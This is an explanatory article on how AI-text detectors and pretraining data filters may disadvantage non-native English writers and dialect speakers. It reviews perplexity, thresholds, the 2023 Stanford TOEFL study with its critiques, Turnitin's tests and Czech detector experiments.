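# Bias against non-native English in AI-text detectors and pretraining data filters

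## What do detectors and pretraining filters measure?

AI-text detectors estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a given text, and universities run them on coursework. AI developers use pretraining filters to select usable web text for training language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Both score writing by how closely it resembles some model or sample of language, and critics have accused both of penalising people who write English as a second language, in a dialect, or from outside the West.

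The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA), the ombuds service for student complaints in England and Wales, summarises one case in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that includes an AI detector, indicated that a high percentage of an international student's assignment was machine-written. At an oral examination, the student explained that, as a second-language speaker of English, they had looked up synonyms on Google. The university took this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. It found the student guilty of unacknowledged AI use and, separately, of collusion, ordered them to retake the module and lowered their overall degree mark by 10%. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint. It thought the collusion finding was reasonable, but said the university had not shown what evidence of AI use had persuaded its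 panel and had not considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native writers. The OIA did not decide whether the student had used AI.

A web page dropped by a filter leaves no such record, so this example is invented, though typical. A guesthouse in Kerala describes its rooms in fluent Indian English, lists nearby temples and bus stops under their local names, and repeats its booking terms in Malayalam. A language identification filter, which keeps only pages it recognises as being in a chosen language, gives the page an English score of 0.60 out of 1. The developer's cut-off is 0.65, so the filter drops the page. The details follow *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), which ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites and found that language classifiers sometimes mislabel English passages containing the names of products, people and places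 outside the English-speaking world. Other low-scoring pages did mix languages.

### Tokens, language models and perplexity

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A text is predictable to the model when its tokens are consistently ones the model considered likely, and perplexity is the usual measure of how unpredictable a text is.

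Suppose that a letter ends with "Thank you very much", that each word is one token, and that the model gave the four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 as they came up. The surprise of a token, in bits, is the number of times one has to halve 1 to reach its probability. So the four surprises are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, which average 1.5. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average:

$$2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$$

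The model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If the letter instead ended "Thank you very kindly", and the model gave "kindly" a probability of 1/64, that token would carry 6 bits, the average would rise to 2.5 bits, and perplexity would double to about 5.7. One unexpected word can greatly change the perplexity of a short text, which is one reason short texts are hard to score.

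For a text of $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the general formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p_i}$$

Some researchers skip the last step and report the average surprise itself, which they call entropy. Both measures always rank texts in the same order.

A text's perplexity depends on the model used to measure it and on the kind of writing. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured the entropy of Czech texts with a small version of Meta's Llama model. In a general corpus, mostly of newspapers and magazines, human writing averaged 3.30 and imitations by OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 2.14. But human-written Wikipedia articles averaged 2.40, much closer to the imitations than to the human writing in the general corpus, probably because Llama had already learned from Wikipedia. A detector that used only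 perplexity would be prone to flagging human-written encyclopaedia articles as AI text.

Detectors and filters do not share a single bias against "bad English", because they can use the same measure, perplexity, in opposite ways. Some detectors treat low perplexity, which means the text is predictable, as a sign of machine writing, so they may wrongly flag people who write predictable prose. Some filters compute perplexity with a model trained on Wikipedia and discard pages that score high, which puts less predictable prose at risk. Many other detectors and filters do not compute perplexity and instead use a classifier trained to distinguish two sets of sample texts.

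### Scores, thresholds and false positives

Detectors and filters usually give each text a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off, called the threshold. A detector flags texts that score above it, while a filter keeps pages that score above it.

For an honest writer, the most important measure of a detector is its false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it flags as machine-written. Given 1,000 human-written essays, the same detector might flag 80 with its threshold at 50 out of 100 (a false positive rate of 8%), 20 with the threshold at 80, and only 3 at 95. Raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more machine-written text. A claim that a detector "has a false positive rate of 1%" therefore means little without the threshold.

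A detector's false positive rate means little without knowing which texts it was measured on. Al Ali and colleagues built a simple detector based on word counts, which wrongly flagged 1.0% of the human texts in a test set drawn from the same corpus as its training data. The same detector flagged 80.2% of abstracts of Czech university theses from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The false positive rate is the share of human-written essays that a detector flags. It is easily confused with the chance that a flagged student is innocent, which also depends on how many essays are machine-written. Suppose a detector flags 80% of machine-written essays and 1% of human-written ones. If 100 essays in 1,000 are machine-written, it flags 80 of those and 9 human-written ones, so about one flag in ten is wrong. If only 10 in 1,000 are machine-written, it flags 8 of those and about 10 human-written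 ones, so more than half the flags are wrong.

Pretraining filters also use thresholds, at a much larger scale. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, uses a model trained to rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Keeping only pages rated 3 or more removed about 92% of the material, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model trained on the corpus. Lucy and colleagues list the cut-offs developers have used with fastText, a popular language classifier, including 0.65 for the RefinedWeb corpus and 0.50 for Meta's first LLaMA model. A score of 0.60 would exclude the Kerala guesthouse's page from RefinedWeb but keep it in LLaMA's training data.

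### Why most of the web is thrown away

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text that a language model first learns from, before it is trained to answer questions or follow instructions. Most of it usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Raw crawled text is full of menus, buttons, duplicated pages and placeholder text, and much of it is in languages that the developer does not want. A developer who has only enough computing power to train on a fraction of the crawl also has good reason to select the best text.

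The cuts are deep. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, an early and much-used corpus whose rules discard lines without closing punctuation, pages of fewer than five sentences and pages containing any word on a list of banned words. Those and similar rules reduced 1.4 trillion tokens of English to 156 billion, or about 11%. More recent recipes can be harsher. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several to a random sample from a crawl of 240 trillion tokens:

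| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English language identification alone | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules (language, repetition, common words and others) | 13% |
| Full DCLM-Baseline recipe (RefinedWeb rules, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

Pretraining filters remove nearly all web pages, whereas a detector should rarely flag an honest essay. The removal of a particular Nigerian page is therefore no evidence of bias. Testing for bias requires comparing groups' survival rates, which can differ greatly even when their removal rates look similar. If a filter removes 98% of one group's pages and 99% of another's, the first group keeps twice the share of its text.

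### Four groups of writers

Complaints about "non-native English" tend to run together people who have rather little in common.

Learners of English make errors and use a limited vocabulary, which affect perplexity in opposite ways. Misspelt words are improbable and raise it, while relying on common words lowers it. Fluent second-language writers may show little of either. The difference in proficiency can matter as much as the difference between native and non-native writers. In the Czech data of Al Ali and colleagues, average entropy was 3.48 for essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years, 3.19 for those by native schoolchildren, and 2.97 for those by proficient non-native writers. The gap between the two non-native groups was larger than the gap between the learners and the schoolchildren, although only 29 of the essays came from proficient non-native writers.

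Speakers of established varieties of English form another group. A variety is a rule-governed form of the language that a community shares, and Indian English is the largest to have developed outside the countries where most people speak English from birth. The linguist Braj Kachru called it "an Indian language in its own right". *Anuvani-LID* (2026), a paper on recognising spoken Indian languages, quotes him and gives a census figure of 128.5 million speakers, nearly all of whom have English as a second or third language. A census would therefore count them as second-language speakers, but a Delhi lawyer who has used English at school and work all her life is not a learner working towards British English. Linguists often place India, Nigeria and Singapore in an "Outer Circle" of English and Britain and the United States in an "Inner Circle". *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of adapting language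 models to dialects, also uses these labels.

Nigerian English is distinct from Nigerian Pidgin, which has its own grammar and vocabulary. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), a study of language identification on web text, compares the Pidgin "abeg, you fit help me?" with "please, can you help me?". Nigerian English and Pidgin can look identical in formal writing, and language classifiers have trouble telling them apart.

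Most speakers of dialects such as African American English are native speakers of English by any definition. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) prefer the name African American Language and describe it as a rule-governed variety that many, but not all, African Americans use, along with some other people. In "He be driving", the word "be" marks something a person does regularly, which linguists call habitual "be". "He at home" leaves out "is". A reader who does not know the rules may take both for mistakes, and a program may in effect do the same if its sample of good English contains neither.

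A finding about one of these groups may not apply to another, because different programs respond to different features of the text. In the best-known study of detectors, Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven detectors flagged Chinese students' essays for the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) far more often than essays by American schoolchildren. That result is evidence about learners taking an exam and does not give a false positive rate for a journalist in Lagos. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's list of banned words removed a disproportionate share of documents in African American English, but a single listed word triggers that filter, regardless of perplexity. The guesthouse page was filtered out because of its place names and its Malayalam, so flawless British grammar would not have prevented its removal.

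### What counts as bias

Bias here means a higher error or removal rate for one group than for another on comparable text. For a detector, the error is a false positive, measured at the same threshold for both groups. For a language identification filter, the error is rejecting an English page because its English score is too low. There is no correct answer about which pages a quality filter should keep, so researchers can only compare how much of each group's text it removes.

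The definition does not mention intent. A rule can disadvantage some people more than others even if nobody intended it to. C4's makers wanted to remove text that was not natural English, and Lucy and colleagues describe filters shaping a corpus in unintended ways.

Bias is also different from inaccuracy. The word-count detector of Al Ali and colleagues wrongly flagged 24.1% of essays by proficient non-native writers of Czech and the same share of essays by native speakers aged 16 to 18. That error rate is too high for any university to use the detector, but on these figures it is not biased. Each group had only 29 essays, seven of them wrongly flagged, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. A detector can also be accurate on average but biased. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of native writers and 2% of non-native writers, its average error rate would be low, but it would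 be four times as likely to accuse an honest non-native writer as an honest native one.

The definition specifies "comparable text" because differences other than first language can also affect scores. If exam essays by adults are compared with classroom essays by thirteen-year-olds, any gap may come from the writers' age or the task as well as from their first language. Web pages have the same problem. In the collection of Lucy and colleagues, 29.2% of East Asian websites fall into a cluster of pages about equipment and production, a subject that many filters score low, so a raw comparison of East Asia with Northern Europe would partly reflect differences in subject matter.

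Filters are also harder to study because web pages, unlike most essays used in studies, rarely come with a record of the author's first language. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to each of 30.9 billion web documents based on its web address, and succeeded for 25.61% of them. They warn that even these labels do not identify where an author lives or their culture. Lucy and colleagues instead used the "about" pages where site owners describe themselves. They identified a country for 63.2% of their websites, but not the owner's first language.

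## What did the 2023 study of TOEFL essays show?

The claim that AI-text detectors are unfair to non-native English writers is based largely on one short paper from Stanford University. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students. They ran the tests in March 2023, three and a half months after the release of ChatGPT. Originality.AI, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT were commercial products. The other two detectors were a free checker from the education non-profit Quill.org and a tool OpenAI published in 2019 to recognise text generated by GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

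The essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT cannot have written them. For comparison, the team used 88 essays by American eighth-graders (aged 13 or 14) from a collection the Hewlett Foundation released for research on automated marking.

The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.22% of the TOEFL essays according to the preprint, or 61.3% in the version published that July in the journal *Patterns*, as reported in Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'* (2023). The seven detectors gave 637 verdicts on the 91 essays, and about 390 were wrong. The two percentages differ by less than one verdict. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 5.1% of the American essays.

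Every detector had a higher false positive rate on the TOEFL essays than on the American ones. The rates ranged from about 48% to 76% on the TOEFL essays and from 0% to 12% on the American ones, according to *Don't use AI detectors for anything important*, an AI Weirdness blog post that describes the paper's chart.

Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors, so a teacher who kept trying tools until one gave a positive result would have accused almost everybody. All seven flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have agreed on about three. The detectors evidently reacted to something those essays had in common, and checking with a second detector offered little protection against an error by the first.

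### Rewriting the essays

Liang and colleagues suspected that plain vocabulary was causing detectors to flag the essays. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL and found that the 18 essays flagged by every detector were significantly more predictable than the other 73. They then changed the wording of both sets of essays to see whether the detectors would classify them differently.

The researchers asked GPT-4 to rewrite the TOEFL essays with the prompt "Enhance the word choices to sound more like that of a native speaker". The essays' perplexity rose, the detectors' average false-positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, and only one essay was flagged by all seven detectors. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to simplify the word choices in the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them. The false-positive rate for those essays rose from about 5% to about 57%.

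The detectors' verdicts changed when the wording did, though topic and argument presumably stayed much the same. This fits the explanation that detectors penalise predictable prose, whoever writes it, and counts against the idea that they were reacting to the exam questions or to what Chinese students tend to write about.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of vocabulary, however, because a language model did the editing. Its instructions mentioned only word choice, but it may also have corrected grammar, joined short sentences or smoothed the style in ways that affected the detectors' results. Having human editors make substitutions from a fixed list would have tested the effect of vocabulary more directly.

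The result for the American essays is harder to interpret. Once ChatGPT has rewritten an essay, flagging it is not clearly a mistake, so some of the 57% flagged may be cases where detectors correctly recognised ChatGPT's output. The TOEFL result does not have this problem, because ChatGPT's involvement should have made flags more common, but they became much rarer. Liang and colleagues noted the paradox that non-native writers might need AI tools to avoid being accused of using them.

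### Abstracts from a machine-learning conference

Exam essays are a narrow sample of what non-native writers produce, so the team also compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a major machine-learning conference. Authors had submitted and revised these papers before ChatGPT came out. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity on average (p = 0.035), and the difference remained after the team adjusted for reviewers' ratings of the papers (p = 0.033).

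This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the essays. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups did not differ, and Liang and colleagues counted only gaps in the direction they had predicted. Counting both directions would double the figure to 0.07, above the customary limit of 0.05. Because the sample is so large, a result this close to the limit also implies a small difference. Country is also only a rough guide to first language, since a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford falls into the native group and a British researcher in Zurich into the non-native one. The comparison measured only perplexity, so it doesn't show whether detectors would have flagged any of the abstracts.

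Al Ali and colleagues later measured both sets of essays with a small Llama model and found an average entropy of 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones, a gap wider than the typical spread within either set. The TOEFL essays were therefore more predictable to a newer model too. This answers a concern Liang and colleagues raised about their own study, that most of the seven detectors were built on GPT-2, which was already old in 2023.

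### Were the two groups comparable?

Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study and acknowledged that the samples were relatively small. Chance is still unlikely to explain a gap of 61% against 5%, but the 91 essays came from one website and may not resemble other learners' writing, or even other TOEFL essays.

The groups also differed in age and task. People mostly take the TOEFL to get into university, so the typical candidate is several years older than an eighth-grader. Candidates prepare for a known format, often by learning stock phrases, which would make their essays more predictable.

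One version of the preprint partly answers the point about age. Its comparison group was 70 American college admission essays, whose writers would have been about 17 or 18, and the detectors were nearly perfect on those too. But 60 of the 70 came from a web page of examples "that worked", so they were successful personal essays, which applicants polish and write to be memorable. A fair comparison would have given both groups the same question under the same conditions.

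The greatest doubt concerns where the TOEFL essays came from and how short they were. The paper names the forum but gives no exam scores and does not explain whether these were real exam answers, practice pieces or samples that somebody had edited. *Ghostbuster* (2023), a paper introducing a detector of that name, gives their median length as 104 words. It also reports tests of five detectors on the same 91 essays and on two larger collections of learners' writing. One was a sample of 1,000 essays from TOEFL 11, a research collection of exam essays by speakers of eleven languages, including Chinese. The other was 1,000 texts from Lang8, an online forum for language learners, many of them Japanese. The false positive rates were:

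| Detector | Liang's 91 essays (median 104 words) | TOEFL 11 (median 315 words) | Lang8 (median 77 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 86.8% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| DetectGPT | 36.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Ghostbuster | 25.3% | 0.1% | 4.5% |

Every detector did worst on Liang's essays. Ghostbuster's developers attributed their tool's drop largely, though not entirely, to length, and found that it became unreliable on texts of 100 tokens or fewer. Length cannot be the main explanation for the other detectors, because they made few errors on the Lang8 texts, which were even shorter. Short texts also tend to have higher perplexity, because the opening words, for which a model has little context, are the hardest to predict. Shortness should therefore have made a writer judged on perplexity alone less likely to be flagged.

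Something else about the 91 essays made them look machine-written. They may have had the plain vocabulary of learners without the usual errors, as one would expect if somebody had corrected them before posting. This is a guess, because nobody has published the essays' history. The table does show that a crude perplexity detector, which wrongly flagged 79 of the 91 essays, flagged only about 2% of a much larger and more varied sample of TOEFL essays. The 61% figure therefore cannot represent even TOEFL candidates in general.

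### Turnitin's reply

Universities were worried mainly about Turnitin, whose detector was involved in the OIA's case. Its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, argued in The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) that the detector should not share the bias, because the company had trained it on writing by multilingual students and by English speakers in the United States and abroad. Later that year Turnitin published its own test, which Adamson described in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*.

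Adamson, a machine-learning scientist at Turnitin, objected that Liang and colleagues had not tested the company's detector and that their essays were all under 150 words, too short for it to score. Both points are correct. The detector came out in April 2023, a few weeks after the Stanford test, and at first required at least 150 words. Turnitin raised the minimum to 300 in May because the detector was more accurate on longer texts, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). But the objections apply only to Turnitin's detector, not to the seven tools in the study, which accepted and classified the short essays.

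The company ran its own test on texts from three public collections of student writing that it had not used to train the detector. It took up to 2,000 texts by native writers and up to 2,000 by learners at each of two lengths, 150 to 300 words and 300 words or more. It switched off the minimum length so that the detector would score the shorter texts.

For texts of 300 words or more, there was no statistically significant gap. In a later white paper, Turnitin (2024) reported false positive rates of 1.35% for learners and 1.30% for native writers. For the model that replaced the original in December 2023, the rates were 0.86% and 0.87%. With 2,000 texts in each group, the original model's rates would amount to 27 wrongly flagged texts by learners and 26 by native writers. A test of that size could easily have missed a true difference of half a percentage point, but not one anywhere near as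 large as the gap in the Stanford study.

Below 300 words, the gap between the groups was larger, and the false positive rate was significantly above the company's target of 1%. Adamson does not say which group fared worse, though it was presumably the learners. He concluded that detectors need longer samples, which is true of many tools but perhaps not all. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared four detectors and found that Pangram largely kept its accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words, while the performance of the others varied from case to case.

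Turnitin was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The white paper also repeats a claim that the detector's false positive rate is below 1%, but the original model slightly exceeded that rate for both groups in this test. More important for universities, Adamson acknowledged that no comparable public collection of full-length university essays by native and non-native writers was available. Most of the learners' texts were short persuasive or informative pieces, closest to secondary-school work. One of the three collections was the Hewlett Foundation's, which had also supplied the American essays in the Stanford study. The test is reasonable evidence about school-style essays of about a page, but it doesn't show how the detector treats a 3,000-word dissertation chapter by a second-language writer.

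### The 61% figure in 2026

The Stanford study tested seven tools as they stood in March 2023, and some of them changed quickly. The Markup reported that by August Quill.org had withdrawn its checker, saying generative AI had become too sophisticated to detect. GPTZero flagged at least 48% of the 91 TOEFL essays in the original study but only 7 of them in the tests reported in *Ghostbuster*. StatsChat (2023), a New Zealand statistics blog, had written in June that later versions might well reduce the bias, but that somebody would need to check.

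Results from newer detectors on the same TOEFL essays vary. Al Ali and colleagues found that Plagramme, a commercial tool, flagged 23.1% of them and none of the American essays. GPTZero and Pangram each report that their current detectors flag none of the 91 TOEFL essays. The essays have been public since 2023, so a company could easily prepare its detector for them.

*GPT detectors can be biased against non-native English writers*, a press release on Scimex from Cell Press, which publishes *Patterns*, wrongly stated that one detector had flagged nearly 98% of the essays. That was the share flagged by at least one of the seven detectors, and the worst single detector flagged about 76%. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) repeats the mistake.

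A more common fault is to quote the figure as though it described detectors in general. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a guest post for the Higher Education Policy Institute in Britain, opens by describing in the present tense what happens when someone runs a student's work through a detector, then goes straight to the test of 91 essays. The website Working Educators dates the study correctly, but then explains why detectors "are" biased, as if the tools had stayed the same. The summary of SilentRoom Journal's *You Didn't Use AI. The Detector Says You Did. Now What?*, from June 2026, reads "AI detectors flagged 61% of real human essays as machine-written", omitting the year of the test and the fact that the writers were learners of English. The same seven detectors wrongly flagged about 5% of the American schoolchildren's essays.

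## Why would a detector take second-language writing for machine writing?

Liang and colleagues traced the false flags to low perplexity. That explanation only works for detectors whose scores depend on how predictable a text is. Some detectors compute simple statistics from the probabilities a language model assigns to a text's tokens. Others compare those probabilities with their expected values under the model at each point. Most of the rest are classifiers trained on samples of human and machine writing.

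### Token statistics

The simplest detectors run the text through a language model, often a small public one such as GPT-2, and record the probability the model assigns to each token. The average of the logarithms of those probabilities is the likelihood score, which carries the same information as perplexity. A related score, log-rank, uses each token's position in the model's ranked list of candidates. After "Thank you very", "much" would probably rank first and "kindly" perhaps twentieth. The tool GLTR counts how often the writer's token ranked first.

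Language models tend to choose tokens to which they assign high probability, so these statistics do help distinguish machine text from human text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, tested several of them on news, encyclopaedia and story passages generated by five older models. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The likelihood score averaged 0.87 and log-rank 0.90, but conditions were favourable because the detector used the same model that had produced the text.

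### What a perplexity score leaves out

To judge who wrote a text, one needs to know how likely a machine would be to write it and also how likely a person would be. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the ideal case, in which both probabilities are known and human and machine texts are equally common. The best possible detector then picks whichever source is more likely. In other words, it flags a text $x$ when this ratio is greater than 1:

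$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{AI})}{p(x \mid \text{human})}$$

Smirnov (2026) points out in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that a perplexity score uses a text's probability under a reference model as a stand-in for how likely a machine is to write it, but ignores how likely a person is to write it. Any human text that is predictable to the model therefore looks machine-made, however often people write that way.

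Suppose that a chatbot, learners of English and native schoolchildren all write exam essays, and that two closing sentences of similar length turn up with these invented frequencies:

| Closing sentence | Chatbot | Learners | Native schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In conclusion, every coin has two sides." | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 10,000 |
| "The city waits, like a patient teacher." | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

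A perplexity detector in effect uses only the chatbot column. It rates the sentence about the coin as far more machine-like than the sentence about the city, because the chatbot is 100 times as likely to write it. But learners write the coin sentence four times as often as the chatbot does. If half the essays come from learners and half from the chatbot, the chance that a machine wrote the coin sentence is 20%, compared with 91% for the city sentence, so the detector ranks the two in the wrong order.

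Suppose instead that the detector divides by a human probability, but takes it from the native schoolchildren. The ratio for the sentence about the coin becomes 10, and the detector flags the learner. Dividing by a human probability protects only people whose writing the human sample represents. Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam writes differently from a scientist working in a second language. Schnell uses this point to reconcile the Stanford result with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for postgraduate courses. Those detectors were nearly perfect, and the study found no evidence that they disadvantaged non-native writers.

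Some errors would remain even with the right human sample. If human and machine texts are equally common, the lowest average error that any detector can achieve is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of writing are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no text that both could produce). If the distance from machine text were 0.9 for native writers and 0.8 for learners, the lowest possible error rates would be 5% and 10%. A group whose prose overlaps more with a machine's is therefore harder to judge, however good the software. Longer texts can help, because they may contain more evidence.

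### Comparison scores

Raw perplexity can also make machine writing look human. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. "Capybara" and "astrophysics" are an improbable pair without the request, which a detector isn't given. The passage had a higher perplexity than the average human text, so a perplexity detector would have classified it as human.

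Comparison detectors deal with this by estimating how surprising a text ought to have been. DetectGPT, an early version, makes about 100 slightly altered copies of the text and checks whether the original is more probable than the copies. A model's own output usually is, while human writing may go either way. Fast-DetectGPT, the method of Bao and colleagues, saves time by leaving the text alone. At each position it draws 10,000 tokens that the model might have put there, given the words before. It then works out the average log-probability of these alternatives, $\mu$, and their spread, $\sigma$, and scores the text as

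$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The numerator equals the expected surprise minus the actual surprise. Human texts scored close to 0 and machine texts around 3.

Binoculars, a detector by Hans and colleagues, instead divides the text's average surprise under one model by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising a closely related model's predictions are under the first. Human writing scores about 1 on average. Binoculars classifies anything below 0.901 as machine-written, including the capybara passage, which scored 0.73.

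This could help a learner. For example, a learner's plain essay might average 2 bits of surprise per token when the models' expected surprise is also 2, while a chatbot's story might average 4 bits when the expected surprise is 5. Perplexity alone would make the essay look more machine-like. The ratio of actual to expected surprise is 1.0 for the essay and 0.8 for the story, so it correctly makes the story look more machine-like.

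Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays from EssayForum, a site where learners of English ask for help with academic writing. It correctly classified 99.67% of them as human, both before and after grammar correction. Smirnov compared formal and informal human writing by measuring how often each score rated a randomly chosen formal text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen informal one. An unbiased score would do so half the time. Log-rank did so 91% of the time and perplexity 68%, against 45% for Binoculars and 33% for Fast-DetectGPT. When Smirnov restored the missing denominator to a perplexity score in small steps, the bias toward flagging formal writers shrank at every step, from 78% to 51%, which is direct evidence that the missing denominator causes the error.

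However, the expected surprise still comes from a language model, so it only approximates how people write. Binoculars can mistake text that a model has memorised for machine writing. Three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried scored well inside the machine range, including the US Constitution at 0.76. Binoculars may also miss more machine text than a trained detector does. In a test by Smirnov on generators that were new to the detectors, Binoculars caught 15.9% of the machine text, while a trained detector with the same false positive rate caught 96.6%.

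### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from many texts labelled "human" or "machine", adjusting itself until it can separate them. The word-count detector of Al Ali and colleagues is a basic example. More often, developers start with an existing language model such as RoBERTa, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called a representation. They then train it further on the labelled texts, which is called fine-tuning.

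A classifier may learn to rely on accidental differences between human and machine text. Al Ali and colleagues fine-tuned RobeCzech, a Czech relative of RoBERTa, and at first it seemed to favour native writers. It correctly recognised 71.6% of essays by Czech schoolchildren as human, but only 52.4% of essays by non-native learners. However, the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces on screen. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the schoolchildren's figure fell to 42.4%, below that of the learners. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned to associate rare characters with human writers.

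### Common words and misspelt words

A detector that flags predictable text will not necessarily flag learners' writing, because common phrases make text more predictable but spelling mistakes make it less so. "Thank you very much" had a perplexity of about 2.8. If a learner writes "Thank you very mach", and the misspelt word gets a probability of 1/64 instead of 1/4, perplexity doubles to about 5.7. The more elegant "Thank you very kindly" had the same effect, so perplexity alone cannot distinguish a spelling mistake from a good choice of word.

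Real misspellings can raise perplexity more than this, because language models break unfamiliar words into several tokens. When Al Ali and colleagues examined learners' essays token by token, they found that the first token of a correctly spelt word was often hard to predict but the rest were easy. In misspelt words, the later tokens were improbable too. Misspellings therefore make a perplexity detector somewhat less likely to flag learners' writing, but they also make learners' web pages more likely to fail a filter that discards high-perplexity text.

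Limited vocabulary has the opposite effect, lowering surprise, and in English this effect seems to be the stronger one. Tang and van Hell (2024), in *Learning to Write Rationally*, used GPT-2 to measure the average surprise of 11,000 TOEFL essays by speakers of eleven first languages. It was lowest for candidates with low marks and rose with proficiency, towards the level of 400 essays by native speakers. The native essays came from another collection with different questions, so that comparison is less reliable than the trend among the learners. Even the trend depends on how surprise is measured. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, a 2025 paper, cites work by Cong in which surprise fell as proficiency rose. Cong used BERT, which predicts a word from the text on both sides of it.

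Tang and van Hell also found that GPT-2's next-word predictions were less certain in the weaker essays. Actual surprise was lower than in native writing and expected surprise was higher, and both differences would move a Fast-DetectGPT score towards "machine". Comparison scores may therefore not entirely remove the disadvantage of a small vocabulary. But the effect may be too small to matter in practice. In the tests reported in *Ghostbuster*, DetectGPT flagged none of 1,000 essays from the same TOEFL collection.

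In Czech, errors appear to make learners' writing less predictable than native writing. Learners' essays had higher entropy than those of native schoolchildren (3.48 against 3.19), a gap far too large to be chance in two sets of 450 essays, whereas the English sets from the Stanford study showed the reverse. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that learners have more opportunities for error in Czech because it has many word endings. That is plausible, but the two comparisons differ in more than language. The Czech essays still contained their mistakes, while the 91 TOEFL essays came from a website and may have been corrected.

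### Three detectors tested in Czech

Al Ali and colleagues ran one word-count detector, one fine-tuned model and one commercial product, Plagramme, on the same groups of writers. The figures for RobeCzech are from a version trained with random characters and spaces mixed into the text, to stop it relying on them. The false positive rates were:

| Detector | Learners | Native schoolchildren | Proficient non-native writers | Native writers aged 16–18 |
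|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| RobeCzech | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |

Non-native writers did not consistently fare worse with any detector. The only statistically significant gap in the table is between learners and schoolchildren for RobeCzech, and there the native writers fared worse. Only Plagramme was about as accurate as a detector a university might use, and it was tested on only 100 essays from each of the first two groups. The difference between 2% and 1% is therefore a single essay, and the test could have missed a moderate bias.

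The team also checked whether the detectors' scores correlated with entropy. Within each set of texts the correlation was weak, on average no stronger than 0.2, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Plagramme's scores on the English essays, including the TOEFL essays it wrongly flagged, had almost no correlation with entropy. Something other than measured predictability must have caused those flags, but the study does not identify it.

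### Typical prose

Smirnov argues that trained classifiers are not safe for people who write predictable prose, despite the classifiers' weak link with entropy. The main experiments used ELECTRA, a small language model, fine-tuned as a detector. It gave formal student essays a median 99.5% probability of being AI text. Actual AI text got a median of only 10.5% when the generator ran at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model choose improbable tokens more often.

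Smirnov argues that fine-tuning mostly amplifies something already present in the model. Before any training in detection, ELECTRA's representation arranges texts by how typical they are, which roughly means how predictable. A simple classifier built on that original representation reached an AUROC of 0.752 on text from generators that were not in its training data. Full fine-tuning reached 0.831, so the original representation already provided about three-quarters of the improvement over chance. The part of the fine-tuned detector unrelated to typicality scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on such text.

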